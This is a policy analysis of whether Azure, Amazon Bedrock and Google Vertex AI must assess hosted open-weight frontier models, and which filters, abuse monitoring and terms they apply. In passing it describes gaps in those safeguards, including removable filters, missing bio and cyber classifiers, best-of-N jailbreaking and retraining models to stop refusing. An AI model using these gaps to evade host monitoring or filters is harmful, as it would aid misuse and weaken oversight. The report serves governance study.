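The act is less clear about a cloud company whose own models already make it a frontier developer. It requires frontier developers to publish a report when they deploy "a new frontier model", but doesn't specify that they must have trained it. Read literally, this could require a report from Google when it adds another company's frontier model to Vertex AI. The duty to write a safety framework is narrower because it concerns the developer's own frontier models. A court might well read the report duty the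 same way, since only the company that trained a model can easily supply some of the required information.

For now, the literal reading would affect few hosted models. DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the computing power needed to meet California's threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B used less than half. A larger open-weight model could cross that threshold, and the question would then matter especially to Microsoft, which has tied its framework's scope to laws of this kind.

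New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it applies to companies that train frontier models, so hosting a model doesn't by itself bring a company under the act. Amendments in 2026 brought its terms closer to California's.

Illinois has gone further on checking compliance. Its law, SB 315, requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring, but the firm doesn't describe how the law would treat a company that only hosts a model. That depends on whether a company must have trained a model to count as its developer under the law. Even a thorough audit of Meta's safety procedures wouldn't test the filter that Azure puts around Llama.

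In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order opposing AI rules that differ from state to state. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can direct federal agencies to challenge one.

### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Crowell & Moring still counted six signatories almost a month later.

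The signatories agree to four layers of control:

- They monitor the capabilities and behaviour of their models during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the process.

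The accord is voluntary. It sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it, according to the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that the text uses "should" for the four layers, although it ends by stating that the companies are committed to them.

Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed the accord, so its statements about what "every company" should do can't bind them. For Google, the wording favours the narrow reading. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) make each company responsible for "its own technology" and for monitoring "its models", and don't mention other developers' models.

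The accord is also aimed at companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Crowell & Moring take this to include companies that only deploy models, a much larger group than those that train them. But the phrase uses "and", while the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models uses "or", so it could equally describe only companies that do both. Google does both, so the phrase doesn't exclude it, but the possessive wording still makes it doubtful that a DeepSeek model on Vertex AI counts.

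If Google did accept that it counted, an outside evaluator would check Google's controls over the hosted model, which neither earlier pledge clearly requires. The companies undertake to ensure that their models don't break into computer systems, but that control would be hard to apply here because a model on a managed endpoint usually just returns text, which the customer's software then acts on. Google could look for suspicious requests but couldn't see or stop what the customer's software did next.

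The accord doesn't trigger the 2023 expiry clause, because it isn't a regulation. Its text, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". It also omits the 2023 promises to mark generated images and publish reports on new models. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea, circulated the draft and described the accord as a start rather than the only thing the industry would do.

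### Rules aimed at Chinese models

Some American proposals single out models by country of origin. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in Congress in June 2025, would have the government list AI from companies tied to China and other foreign adversaries, and would bar federal agencies from using listed products, with exceptions such as research. Because the bill is about government purchasing, a cloud would lose some federal business but wouldn't have to test a model or remove it for other customers. In autumn 2026, all three clouds were still selling Chinese models.

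In January 2024, the US Commerce Department published a different proposal, which would require American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. Because the proposal concerns who rents the machines, it could cover a Chinese company renting them to train its own model but would not affect an American company using Kimi on Bedrock.

These measures mainly address national security concerns such as espionage, dependence on a rival's technology and access to American computing power. The pledges cover what a model can do and how people might misuse it. A purchasing ban would apply to a small, harmless DeepSeek model but not to a Llama model that could help with a cyberattack. A host that removes a Chinese model because of such a rule may therefore not have assessed the model's risks, and a Chinese model that it can still legally sell is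 not necessarily safe.

| Instrument | Who is bound | Whether hosting counts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | The provider, which developed or commissioned the model and placed it on the market | Not by itself. A host can become the provider by modifying the model heavily, or possibly if the developer has excluded the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for models of which they are the provider | Not by itself, with the same exceptions |
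| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Not by itself. Arguable for deployment reports if the host is also a frontier developer |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Companies that train frontier models | Not by itself |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Companies subject to its safety audits | Depends on its definition of a developer |
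| White House accord of September 2026 (voluntary) | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Microsoft and Amazon haven't signed. Doubtful for Google |
| No Adversarial AI Act (bill) | Federal agencies | No safety duty for the host, but agencies couldn't use listed models |

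## What Azure does with the open-weight models it hosts

No law or agreement clearly requires Microsoft to assess a model just because Azure hosts it. How Microsoft handles Llama or DeepSeek therefore depends mostly on its own policies and contracts, which differ between the models it sells itself and those other companies sell through its catalogue.

### Models sold by Azure and models from partners

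Microsoft Foundry divides its catalogue into models "sold directly by Azure" and models "from partners and community". The first group contains all of OpenAI's models on Azure and what Microsoft calls "specific, selected models" from other developers, including Meta, Mistral AI, DeepSeek and xAI. Microsoft bills customers for these models, supports them and guarantees a level of service.

The second group makes up the vast majority of the catalogue. Microsoft says the developers of these models usually validate them and handle support and maintenance. The developers set the licence terms and the price, and Microsoft classes the models as "Non-Microsoft Products". In both groups, the customer is responsible for choosing a suitable model, obeying the law and taking steps against misuse.

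The same model can be in both groups. A price list from Maxim AI shows DeepSeek V4 Pro on Azure under two names. One has the prefix "FW", which Microsoft uses for models that Fireworks runs. The Fireworks version costs about a tenth more, but Microsoft takes on much less responsibility for it.

Microsoft has also made customer-run deployments more like managed endpoints. In June 2026 it introduced a service that spares customers from maintaining the virtual machines and the software that runs the model (*Announcing Foundry Managed Compute*, 2026). Customers still choose from thousands of models and can train them further. But Microsoft now operates more of the system, which makes it harder to argue that only the customer deploys the model.

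### Safety testing before a model is listed

In a guide to its testing tools, Microsoft says it used its Responsible AI Standard, the company's internal rules for AI, to evaluate the models sold by Azure. It says it has not evaluated any other models in the catalogue, such as those from Hugging Face and Fireworks. By that account, Microsoft has not evaluated the version of Kimi K3 that Azure customers get through Fireworks.

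In the announcement of the Fireworks service, davevoutila recommended it to customers who need the latest open models from "emerging frontier labs". Those are the open-weight models most likely to be powerful enough for the pledges to cover, but Microsoft doesn't evaluate them when it offers them through Fireworks. When it launched the service, Microsoft promised to maintain "the highest levels of safety and security" without explaining how that applied to models it hadn't tested.

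davevoutila says the models Microsoft does evaluate undergo "rigorous" assessments of safety and risk. Neither he nor the guide specifies the tests, who makes the final decision or what result would keep a model out of the catalogue. Microsoft says its documentation and transparency reports inform customers about these models' risks, safeguards and limitations. That statement doesn't commit it to publishing results on the biological, chemical or cyber risks that a Seoul assessment would need to cover.

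Customers can use a form in the catalogue to ask Microsoft to add a model. Microsoft's overview of the catalogue doesn't explain who approves a listing. Hugging Face (2026) describes its collection on Foundry as "curated" and says it changes weekly, which would leave little time to study severe risks thoroughly.

Microsoft said in the key findings of its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) that its reviews and red-teaming before release had included every flagship model added to the Azure OpenAI Service and every release of Phi, its own family of small models. These were examples, so the reviews may also have covered other developers' open-weight models, but the key findings don't name any.

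Microsoft published its next report in September 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *Microsoft tightens AI governance as agentic risks rise*). By then it had rewritten the Responsible AI Standard to set separate requirements for models, platform services and applications. A managed endpoint for Llama would most naturally count as a platform service, so Microsoft could apply internal rules to the endpoint without treating Llama as its own model. The broad reading of the Seoul text relies on a similar distinction, based on the word "system". But Microsoft's online summary of the report doesn't list the requirements for platform services, so it is unclear whether they include testing the underlying model.

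The new standard also separates the duties of developers and deployers. The chapter on deployers covers other companies' AI applications that Microsoft uses internally. Staff must study the supplier's documentation, review the risks of the planned use, add safeguards and watch for problems after launch. Microsoft is therefore willing to call itself the deployer of something it didn't develop, but the chapter doesn't show that it applies the same process to models it hosts for customers.

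According to Lagonsin, Foundry is also certified under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. The certification covers a company's management procedures and doesn't show that anyone has tested a particular model for dangerous capabilities.

### Scans for malware, backdoors and tampering

In March 2025, Microsoft announced that it scans its "highest-visibility models" before release. It described four checks:

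- A malware scan looks for malicious code hidden in the model's files.
- A vulnerability scan looks for known and newly discovered security flaws.
- A backdoor scan looks for signs that the model could run unauthorised commands or contact outside computers.
- An integrity check looks for tampering or corruption in the model's layers and other components.

A model's entry in the catalogue shows whether Microsoft has scanned it. Microsoft didn't define "highest-visibility", and VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* points out that Microsoft never claimed to give every model the same review. For DeepSeek-R1, specialists also examined the source code and attacked the system to find weaknesses.

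These scans protect the computers that run a model, since an infected file could give an intruder access to the customer's network. But a model can explain how to break into a web server without containing any malicious code. Its knowledge is spread across billions of parameters that work as the developer intended, so it can pass all four checks. A version that somebody had openly retrained to stop refusing dangerous requests could pass them too.

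A clean scan therefore doesn't show how much the model would help someone attack a computer or make a weapon. Only tests of the model's answers, such as red-teaming, can show that. Microsoft warned that no scan can detect every malicious action and advised customers to base their trust in a model mainly on their trust in its developer.

Microsoft also said in March 2025 that it hosted all of Foundry's models on its own servers, with no connection to their developers while they ran. A year later, it added models that run on Fireworks AI's own serving software, so customers can't assume that the 2025 description still covers the whole catalogue. Hugging Face says Microsoft builds and scans the software that runs Hugging Face models on managed compute. This helps protect the customer's systems, but the software doesn't determine whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent.

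### Tests that customers can run

Microsoft advises customers to run their own safety evaluations, whichever group a model belongs to, and sells a tool for this. The tool uses one copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to send hostile requests to the customer's application and another to label the answers. It tests for hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm content, for copyrighted material and for jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's rules.

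Microsoft checked the automatic labels against human labels on 500 English texts and 500 items involving images. The labels agreed less often on violence and hate than on sexual content and self-harm. Microsoft says the tool isn't meant to replace manual red-teaming. The tool also doesn't measure biological, chemical or cyber capabilities, so a bank using an unevaluated Kimi model could run every available test without learning anything about those risks.

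When customers fine-tune a model it sells, Microsoft says it runs a safety evaluation that checks the fine-tuned model for harmful responses and records only whether the customer may deploy it. Because the evaluation doesn't depend on how much computing power the customer used, it could catch a short round of fine-tuning that removed a model's safeguards, which the one-third rule in Microsoft's safety framework would miss. But Microsoft says the evaluation uses Azure's "risk and safety metrics", and the categories in its testing tool suggest that those metrics may not cover help with weapons or cyberattacks.

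### The default content filter

Azure's default filter checks requests and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rates text as safe, low, medium or high in severity. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* lists medium as the default threshold for text models, so the filter blocks anything rated medium or high. The threshold for image models is low, so the filter also blocks anything rated low.

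The filter is on by default for language models that Microsoft offers as managed endpoints. On managed compute, customers have to add one themselves. It is less clear whether models run by Fireworks have a filter by default. In documentation for an older version of the Foundry website, Microsoft says default protections apply to all Foundry models except audio models. In its general guide to "guardrails", the newer name for these filters, Microsoft promises default protections only for models sold by Azure.

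Microsoft's documents also conflict on who can turn the filter off. In the older instructions, Microsoft says customers can turn it off for individual endpoints, and warns that it doesn't run when they call the model through an interface other than Microsoft's Model Inference API. In the general guide, Microsoft says only approved customers can turn it off for models sold by Azure. Under Microsoft's limited access rules, applicants must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme.

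Any customer can weaken the filter without approval by raising the threshold from medium to high, which lets through everything rated medium. The guide labels the high threshold "most restrictive", although it blocks the least. A customer who builds an agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks with other software) can also give the agent its own guardrail, which completely replaces the model's guardrail even if the agent's is weaker.

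### Biological, chemical and cyber misuse

The guardrails can check for twelve risks, none of which is biological, chemical or cyber misuse. The check for "user prompt attacks" detects jailbreaks, and the check for "indirect attacks" detects malicious instructions hidden in a document or website that the model reads. Both protect the customer's application from attack, but neither is designed to detect a user who wants the model's help to attack somebody else.

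The violence category covers some of this. In its definitions for OpenAI's models on Azure, Microsoft rates instructions for violence against people or infrastructure as medium severity and plans for a bombing as high. The default filter should therefore block a request for help blowing up a hospital.

But the same definitions treat terms used in ordinary scientific and medical contexts as safe. A question about growing a bacterium can look like routine laboratory work, and a request to find a flaw in a program can look like software testing, so the filter might let both through even if the user planned an attack. Microsoft has trained and tested the text filters specifically in eight languages and warns that their quality may vary in others.

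With no filter aimed at these dangers, the main barrier may be the model's refusals, which depend on how the developer trained it. Microsoft says in its 2026 summary that it has extended the coverage of its safety classifiers, but it doesn't say which risks they now cover. The default filter is therefore weak evidence that Microsoft has dealt with the severe risks the Seoul commitments describe.

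### Abuse monitoring

Microsoft's abuse monitoring covers the open-weight models sold by Azure as well as OpenAI's models. In July 2025, Microsoft described the monitoring only for OpenAI's models. It extended its privacy documentation to all models sold by Azure on 3 October 2025, but the wider monitoring may have started earlier.

Automated checks first look for signs of repeated misuse. If they find any, the system may select a sample of the customer's requests and the model's answers for review, usually by another AI model. Microsoft employees can examine flagged material if necessary. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, those employees must be based there. Microsoft can then restrict or suspend the customer's access.

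Because monitoring looks for patterns, it can catch things that a filter misses. For example, one question about a security flaw may be innocent, but hundreds of questions about different companies' systems could suggest an attack. Monitoring also checks for breaches of Microsoft's terms, not just the four kinds of harm the filter covers.

Approved customers can opt out of human review and of the data storage it requires. Automated review may continue. If it detects severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again to reduce the customer's risk of losing access. Microsoft says some of its advanced models may have stricter rules for opting out.

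The description of monitoring doesn't cover partner models. Microsoft's instructions say that Fireworks models launched as a preview that customers had to enable for each Azure subscription. Microsoft's general terms for generative AI previews allow it to store requests and answers and review them for abuse, but don't commit it to doing so. These terms apply to Microsoft's own AI services, however, and Microsoft classes Fireworks as a non-Microsoft product.

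The table separates what Microsoft documents from what it only asserts or leaves unstated.

| Safeguard | Sold by Azure | Partner's managed endpoint | Through Fireworks | Managed compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation by Microsoft | Asserted, without details of the tests | Documented: none | Documented: none | Documented: none for Hugging Face models |
| Default content filter | Documented: yes | Documented for language models, in the older instructions | Unclear: the documents conflict | Documented: none built in |
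| Abuse monitoring | Documented: yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The number of models with weaker assurances is growing. In August 2026, Microsoft was promoting 26 Fireworks models to startups through a programme offering up to $150,000 in credits, according to MENA Startup Digest's *Microsoft Makes 26 Fireworks AI Models Available to Startups on Azure Foundry*. They included models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

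### Terms of use and who can enforce them

All Foundry customers must follow Microsoft's acceptable use policy and its code of conduct for AI services, whichever model they use. Microsoft updated the code to match the EU's AI Act, for instance by expressly banning social scoring, the practice of rating people by their behaviour. Microsoft enforces these rules by limiting or suspending access.

Some models carry additional terms. Customers who use the Llama models sold by Azure agree not to use them for activities that risk death or injury, including work on chemical or biological weapons. The terms also ban espionage but don't mention cyberattacks in general. Microsoft names Meta as an "intended third-party beneficiary", which means Meta can enforce these terms against an Azure customer even though the contract is with Microsoft. xAI has the same right under the terms for Grok.

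Meta and xAI would find it hard to use this right, because Microsoft doesn't give developers access to customers' requests or the models' answers. If a customer used Llama to plan a chemical attack, Meta would have no direct way to find out. Microsoft is better placed to detect the misuse. The additional terms restrict only the customer, so Meta couldn't use them to make Microsoft test or monitor Llama.

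The terms for Mistral's models could discourage safety testing. They forbid customers to bypass the models' moderation or carry out "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" on them. Red-teaming often involves this, yet Microsoft tells customers to do their own safety evaluations. A cautious customer would want written permission before red-teaming a Mistral model.

Microsoft's list of model-specific terms has no entry for DeepSeek or Kimi, so only Microsoft's general terms apply to the versions Azure sells. No clause in the list gives DeepSeek or Moonshot, Kimi's developer, the right to enforce those terms.

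### How Microsoft withdraws a model

Microsoft says it retires models to keep its selection up to date. It may retire a model when a newer version or a better model in the same family arrives, and it publishes retirement dates and suggested replacements. For some models, customers can choose to be upgraded to the new version automatically.

This explanation doesn't mention withdrawing a model for being dangerous, and it gives no example of Microsoft doing so. The safety framework's promise to pause risky deployments doesn't cover a model just because Microsoft hosts it.

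Microsoft could also restrict a model without removing it. It already classes some of the models it sells as "limited access" and decides which customers are eligible, while the rest are open to all Azure customers by default. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, was available on Foundry only as a restricted research preview, with priority for defensive cybersecurity. Microsoft could similarly restrict an open-weight model that proved unusually good at cyberattacks, but the restriction would apply only to the copy on Azure.

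## What Amazon Bedrock does with the open-weight models it hosts

Amazon's safety framework covers only models that Amazon developed, so it doesn't require tests of the DeepSeek, GLM or Kimi models on Bedrock. Any testing or monitoring of those models depends on AWS's terms and how it runs the service.

### The models added in February 2026

On 10 February 2026, AWS added six open-weight models to Bedrock: Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3 Coder Next, MiniMax M2.1 and two versions of GLM 4.7. Only two of their developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, had signed the Seoul commitments. In the launch notice, AWS described the models' reasoning, coding ability and cost, but reported no safety testing by itself or the developers and didn't mention filters or misuse. AWS may have tested the models without announcing it.

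AWS called the six models "the most capable open weights models available today" and promised "frontier-class performance". These advertising claims don't settle whether the models meet the pledges' capability tests, which also compare a model with closed ones. But they make it harder for Amazon to argue that the models are too weak to be worth assessing.

AWS runs the six models on Project Mantle, its software for serving large models, which it says makes adding new models simpler and faster. AWS doesn't say whether adding a model includes a safety review. According to its *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, access to all Bedrock models has been on by default since October 2025 for users with the right account permissions, which the customer's administrators control.

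AWS says on its security blog that Bedrock's models are "inherently designed with safety mechanisms". For an open-weight model, the developer would have built these in during training. AWS makes the claim about all the models on Bedrock, so it is weak evidence that Kimi K2.5 reliably refuses dangerous requests.

### Automated abuse detection

AWS describes its checks for misuse in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, a page it rewrote between June and November 2026. The June version gives more detail about how the checks work. As in 2023, classifiers check requests and answers. They label harmful content with the type of harm and a confidence level. AWS uses the results to look for recurring behaviour. It said it "may" run the classifiers on other developers' models as well as its own, including models customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock.

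AWS kept the word "may" in the November version, so it still doesn't promise to check the use of open-weight models. That version no longer explains how the classifiers work. The only example of harmful text in the June version is content that incites violence, and neither version mentions biological, chemical or cyber misuse.

In June, AWS said that it did not store requests or answers and that nobody reviewed them. This still appears to be the rule for open-weight models. The November version lists the models for which AWS stores text to detect abuse, all of them closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. AWS expressly excludes OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and the "Safeguard" version of each. One exception applies to all models. If AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may store and review the image and report it to the authorities.

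Model developers learn little about how customers use their models. AWS said in June, as it had in 2023, that it might share the classifiers' overall results with developers, but not what anyone had written. The May 2026 Service Terms also let AWS tell a developer about a customer's use of its model, as long as AWS leaves out the customer's content.

If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the customer to ask for an explanation. It can suspend access to one model or all of Bedrock if the customer doesn't reply or doesn't follow the rules.

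### Bedrock Guardrails

Bedrock Guardrails, AWS's content filter, can block harmful content and topics that the customer specifies, and can detect attempts to get around a model's instructions. In November 2025, AWS improved how the filter handles requests and answers that contain computer code. That could help against some cyber misuse, but AWS presented the change as better support for programming.

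Customers decide whether to use Guardrails. AWS's security blog says they "can" add their own safety systems to those built into the models. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* gives an example of suspicious activity in which a user logs in from a new location and removes the guardrails, so anyone with the right permissions can evidently remove them. A company can also share its guardrails across all its accounts, so a bank, for example, could give every team the same filter.

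Microsoft, by contrast, switches a filter on by default for the language models it sells on Azure. An optional filter mainly helps honest customers who want to stop end users from misusing an assistant or to catch the model's mistakes. A customer who plans to write malware with DeepSeek has no reason to switch it on. Without it, the only obstacles are the model's own refusals and whatever abuse detection AWS chooses to run.

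### The ban on circumventing safety filters

The AWS Responsible AI Policy, last updated in January 2025, expressly applies to third-party models. It forbids customers to "intentionally circumvent safety filters and functionality" or to prompt a model to act in ways that break AWS's policies. The policy doesn't mention cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons by name, but it bans harming people. AWS says its general Acceptable Use Policy also bans illegal activity and encouraging terrorism.

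The ban doesn't require anyone to use a guardrail, and a customer who never added one has none to circumvent. Removing one's own guardrail also looks more like changing a setting than circumvention. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, quotes a stricter clause specific to Bedrock in *Prohibition on Circumventing Model Safety Features* and records the clause's removal in July 2026. That clause doesn't appear in the Bedrock section of AWS's official terms of 11 May, so the Responsible AI Policy is the safer text to rely on.

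The Service Terms allow customers to evaluate AWS's services, and anyone who discloses the results must include what others need to repeat the test. But red-teaming usually involves trying to get past a model's safeguards, and the policy makes no exception for research, so a customer who wants to red-team Kimi on Bedrock should ask AWS first. Because the weights are public, the customer could also test a copy on its own machines, although this wouldn't show how well AWS's abuse detection works.

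AWS also bars customers from removing watermarks or similar marks from a model's output. It says only that output "may" carry such marks, so the rule doesn't show that another developer's image model on Bedrock adds any.

The Service Terms list Bedrock among AWS's own AI services but class other developers' models on it as "Third-Party Content". As of May 2026, AWS's promise to defend customers against copyright claims over model output covered its own Nova and Titan models but no other developer's. The contract thus treats Bedrock as Amazon's service even when the model belongs to someone else, which is consistent with the broad reading of the Seoul commitments.

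### What AWS requires for Claude Fable 5.1

Bedrock also offers Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from Anthropic, under much stricter conditions. Anthropic has designated it a "Covered Model", which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as a model that is far more capable than earlier ones and creates "elevated risk if misused". The conditions apply on every cloud that offers the model.

Bedrock customers cannot use the model until they change a setting to allow human review. At the model's launch, AWS said it would keep requests and answers for up to 30 days and that Amazon staff could review them. AWS's documents differ on how much the staff may read. The abuse detection page limits human review to text that a classifier has flagged, but AWS's *Data retention* allows the company to review any request. Some eligible customers can use the model with no retention until the end of 2026.

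When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, AWS required customers to let it share their data with Anthropic. By September, AWS was doing this review itself and no longer passed the text on. ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026) records that on 2 September AWS deleted the sentence about transferring customers' content to Anthropic.

Anthropic requires retention because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* cites "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a request, hoping that one gets through. It also cites long-running spying campaigns by governments.

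For an open-weight model, AWS could still count how often a customer sets off a classifier, so it might notice hundreds of versions of the same dangerous request. The spying campaign is harder to catch this way because if each request looks innocent, AWS has no flagged requests to count, and without stored text nobody can read the requests together later.

### Why no open-weight model carries this condition

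AWS doesn't list a retention or review requirement for any open-weight model. This may be because the developer of a closed model can demand such a condition by contract, while the developer of an open-weight model has already published its weights under a licence.

AWS's account supports this, saying that some developers require human review "as a condition of access to their models" and that AWS reviews content only for those models. The sales terms in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* are also consistent with it. Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock under its own contract, which lets Anthropic question customers about their use, suspend them, and change the terms with 30 days' notice. AWS itself sells the Qwen models under the licences that Alibaba published with the weights, and because AWS can download those weights, Alibaba can't threaten to withhold them.

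Open-weight developers have mostly chosen to give up their bargaining power, but a licence could still contain such a condition. Meta's terms for Llama already restrict what people may do with the model, and a developer could in principle require hosts to keep records. This would be unusual and would make the model less open, and the developer normally couldn't add the requirement to a version it had already released.

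Whether Anthropic requires AWS to store data for abuse detection also depends on how capable the model is. AWS stores none when customers use Claude Opus 4.8, another closed Anthropic model, although Anthropic could presumably have required it because it controls the model.

AWS stores flagged text for OpenAI's closed models but not for the open-weight ones. This may simply be because AWS and OpenAI consider gpt-oss less dangerous, since it reached Bedrock in August 2025, about a year before closed models such as GPT-5.6 Sol appeared in AWS's documentation. An open-weight model as capable as Fable 5 would better test whether AWS treats models differently because their weights are open. If the four-to-seven-month lag that AISI measured on cyber tasks holds, such a model would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027.

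Neither explanation shows that AWS couldn't impose the condition itself. It sells the Qwen models directly, it writes Bedrock's terms, and it already has the settings, storage and staff to review the use of Fable. It may have commercial reasons not to. Some companies don't want a cloud provider to keep their text, and InfoQ (2026) described a way for them to block retention across their organisation except in approved accounts. If AWS required retention for Kimi, customers could move to another cloud that ran the same model without that requirement. They can't avoid the condition on Fable by switching clouds, because Anthropic applies it everywhere.

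### Herzog on AWS's responsibilities as a host

Three days after Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic asked AWS to withdraw it for all users, along with Claude Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model but has fewer safeguards. Anthropic cited a US government export control directive. InfoQ reports that the directive didn't affect any other models on AWS. Moonshot couldn't make AWS withdraw a Kimi model just by asking, because AWS doesn't depend on Moonshot for access to the weights.

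Amy Herzog, AWS's chief information security officer, wrote *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* (2026) just before Fable 5 returned. She says AWS considers its responsibilities to "the Internet and society as a whole" as well as to its customers when it releases models. AWS's AI Red Team had worked with Anthropic to improve Fable 5's protections. If a request triggers them, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. Herzog says the most important aim is to stop attackers from using the model for deep research into software flaws before companies, governments and universities can protect themselves.

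Here AWS accepts some responsibility for the safety of a model it didn't train. Herzog also writes of AWS "releasing" such models, which somewhat supports the view that a host can make one of the "public releases" covered by the White House red-teaming promise. But she is describing work with one partner, not interpreting either pledge, and she doesn't publish the red team's results.

Herzog doesn't mention open-weight models. Her argument about giving defenders a head start doesn't apply well to them, because AWS can't delay attackers' access to weights that are already public. AWS can still decide whether Bedrock makes a model easier to misuse. GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI reported had produced working attacks on Firefox, was available on Bedrock in November. Responsibilities to society as a whole seem to extend to hosting that model, but the only red-teaming Herzog describes is the work on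 Fable.

The table separates what AWS documents from what it only asserts or leaves unstated.

| Safeguard | Open-weight models on Bedrock | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on Bedrock |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing by AWS | Not stated in the February 2026 launch notice | Asserted for Fable 5, without results |
| Safeguards built into the model | Asserted for all models at once | Asserted, with more detail for Fable 5 |
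| Automated abuse detection | Documented: AWS may use it | Documented: AWS checks stored text |
| Storage of text to detect abuse | Documented: no requirement | Documented: up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| Human review of text | Documented: no requirement | Documented: possible, with exceptions |

### Models that customers run or import

Customers who use SageMaker JumpStart launch and control their own copies of a model. The Responsible AI Policy still applies, because AWS's Service Terms extend it to all the AI services and third-party models that AWS provides. But the clause allowing automated abuse detection is in the Bedrock section, and JumpStart isn't on the list of AI services in that part of the terms.

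AWS can monitor some models on SageMaker. Its *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated checks on requests and answers for Nova Forge models, which customers build from Amazon's own Nova. So if AWS doesn't check a customer's copy of Llama in the same way, the reason is unlikely to be purely technical. Customers may expect more privacy when they run a model themselves, but AWS evidently doesn't think this rules out checks on Nova Forge models.

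Bedrock also lets customers import their own models by uploading the weights, which it then runs as a managed service. AWS has accepted Qwen3 models since September 2025 and gpt-oss models since November 2025. A customer may have trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests before uploading it, so even a thorough test of the original wouldn't show how the imported version behaves. AWS's right to use abuse detection on Bedrock is broad enough to cover these models. The ban on circumventing "safety filters and functionality" might also cover training a model to stop refusing, but the policy doesn't define those words.

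An imported model is a difficult case for the broad reading of the Seoul commitments. Because Amazon runs the model, it is easier to call Amazon the deployer than when a customer uses JumpStart. But the customer chose the weights and decided to put them into use, so the argument that Amazon is the deployer is weaker than for Kimi K3, which Amazon chose to offer in its catalogue.

Customers can also fine-tune some open-weight models within Bedrock. In June 2026, an AWS page warned that they might have to pay for a failed fine-tuning job if automated tests found that the model's answers conflicted with the developer's licence or policies. AWS was therefore prepared to test modified models against the developer's rules, but if the developer's licence put no limits on use, there would have been no rule to enforce, however dangerous the model's answers were. The November version of the page no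 longer mentions the tests.

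## What Google Vertex AI does with the open-weight models it hosts

Google, like AWS, keeps its closest monitoring for a few closed models. It also relies heavily on customers running open-weight models themselves, and in 2026 it began steering them further toward doing so.

On 22 April 2026, Google made Vertex AI part of a larger product, Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Some of Google's documentation still uses the name Vertex AI, and the model catalogue is still called Model Garden.

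### Managed and customer-run models

In October 2026, Google offered twenty open models as managed endpoints, not counting two embedding models. It had announced in July that fourteen of them would close on 21 October. The retirement schedule from Google Cloud includes all the managed Qwen and Kimi models. Google's release notes for October mention neither the closures nor a delay. If Google kept to its schedule, customers could get these models after that date:

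| Family | Managed endpoint | Customer-run |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick and Scout | Llama 3.3 and others |
| Mistral | Yes, as partner models | Yes |
| DeepSeek | V4.1-Flash, and an updated version from November | R1, V3.1, V3.2 |
| Qwen | None | Several Qwen3 models |
| GLM | GLM 5.2 | GLM 4.7 and 5 |
| Kimi | None | Kimi K2 |

Mistral's managed models don't appear on Google's list of open models because Google Cloud classes them as partner models, along with Anthropic's Claude. Mistral makes both open and closed models, so the partner label doesn't indicate whether a particular model's weights are public.

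For each endpoint it planned to close, Google recommended that customers run the same model themselves, though they could also switch to another managed endpoint. A bank that followed Google's recommendation for Kimi K2 would still use a Kimi model on Google's machines, but the bank would now be deploying it. That would weaken any claim that Google's Seoul commitments cover the model. Google didn't present the closures as a safety measure.

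Google still supplies ready-made containers, which package the programs needed to run a model, for customer-run copies of DeepSeek, Qwen3, Llama and Gemma. When a model is available in both customer-run and managed versions, Google Cloud puts "API Service" in the name of the managed version's catalogue entry to distinguish it.

### What Google checks before listing a model

Google calls its managed open models a "curated list" but doesn't explain how it chooses them. In its guide to Model Garden, Google Cloud promises "thorough testing and benchmarking" of the containers, not the models. It also scans the containers for security flaws. For models from "featured partners", it scans the weight files to make sure they are authentic.

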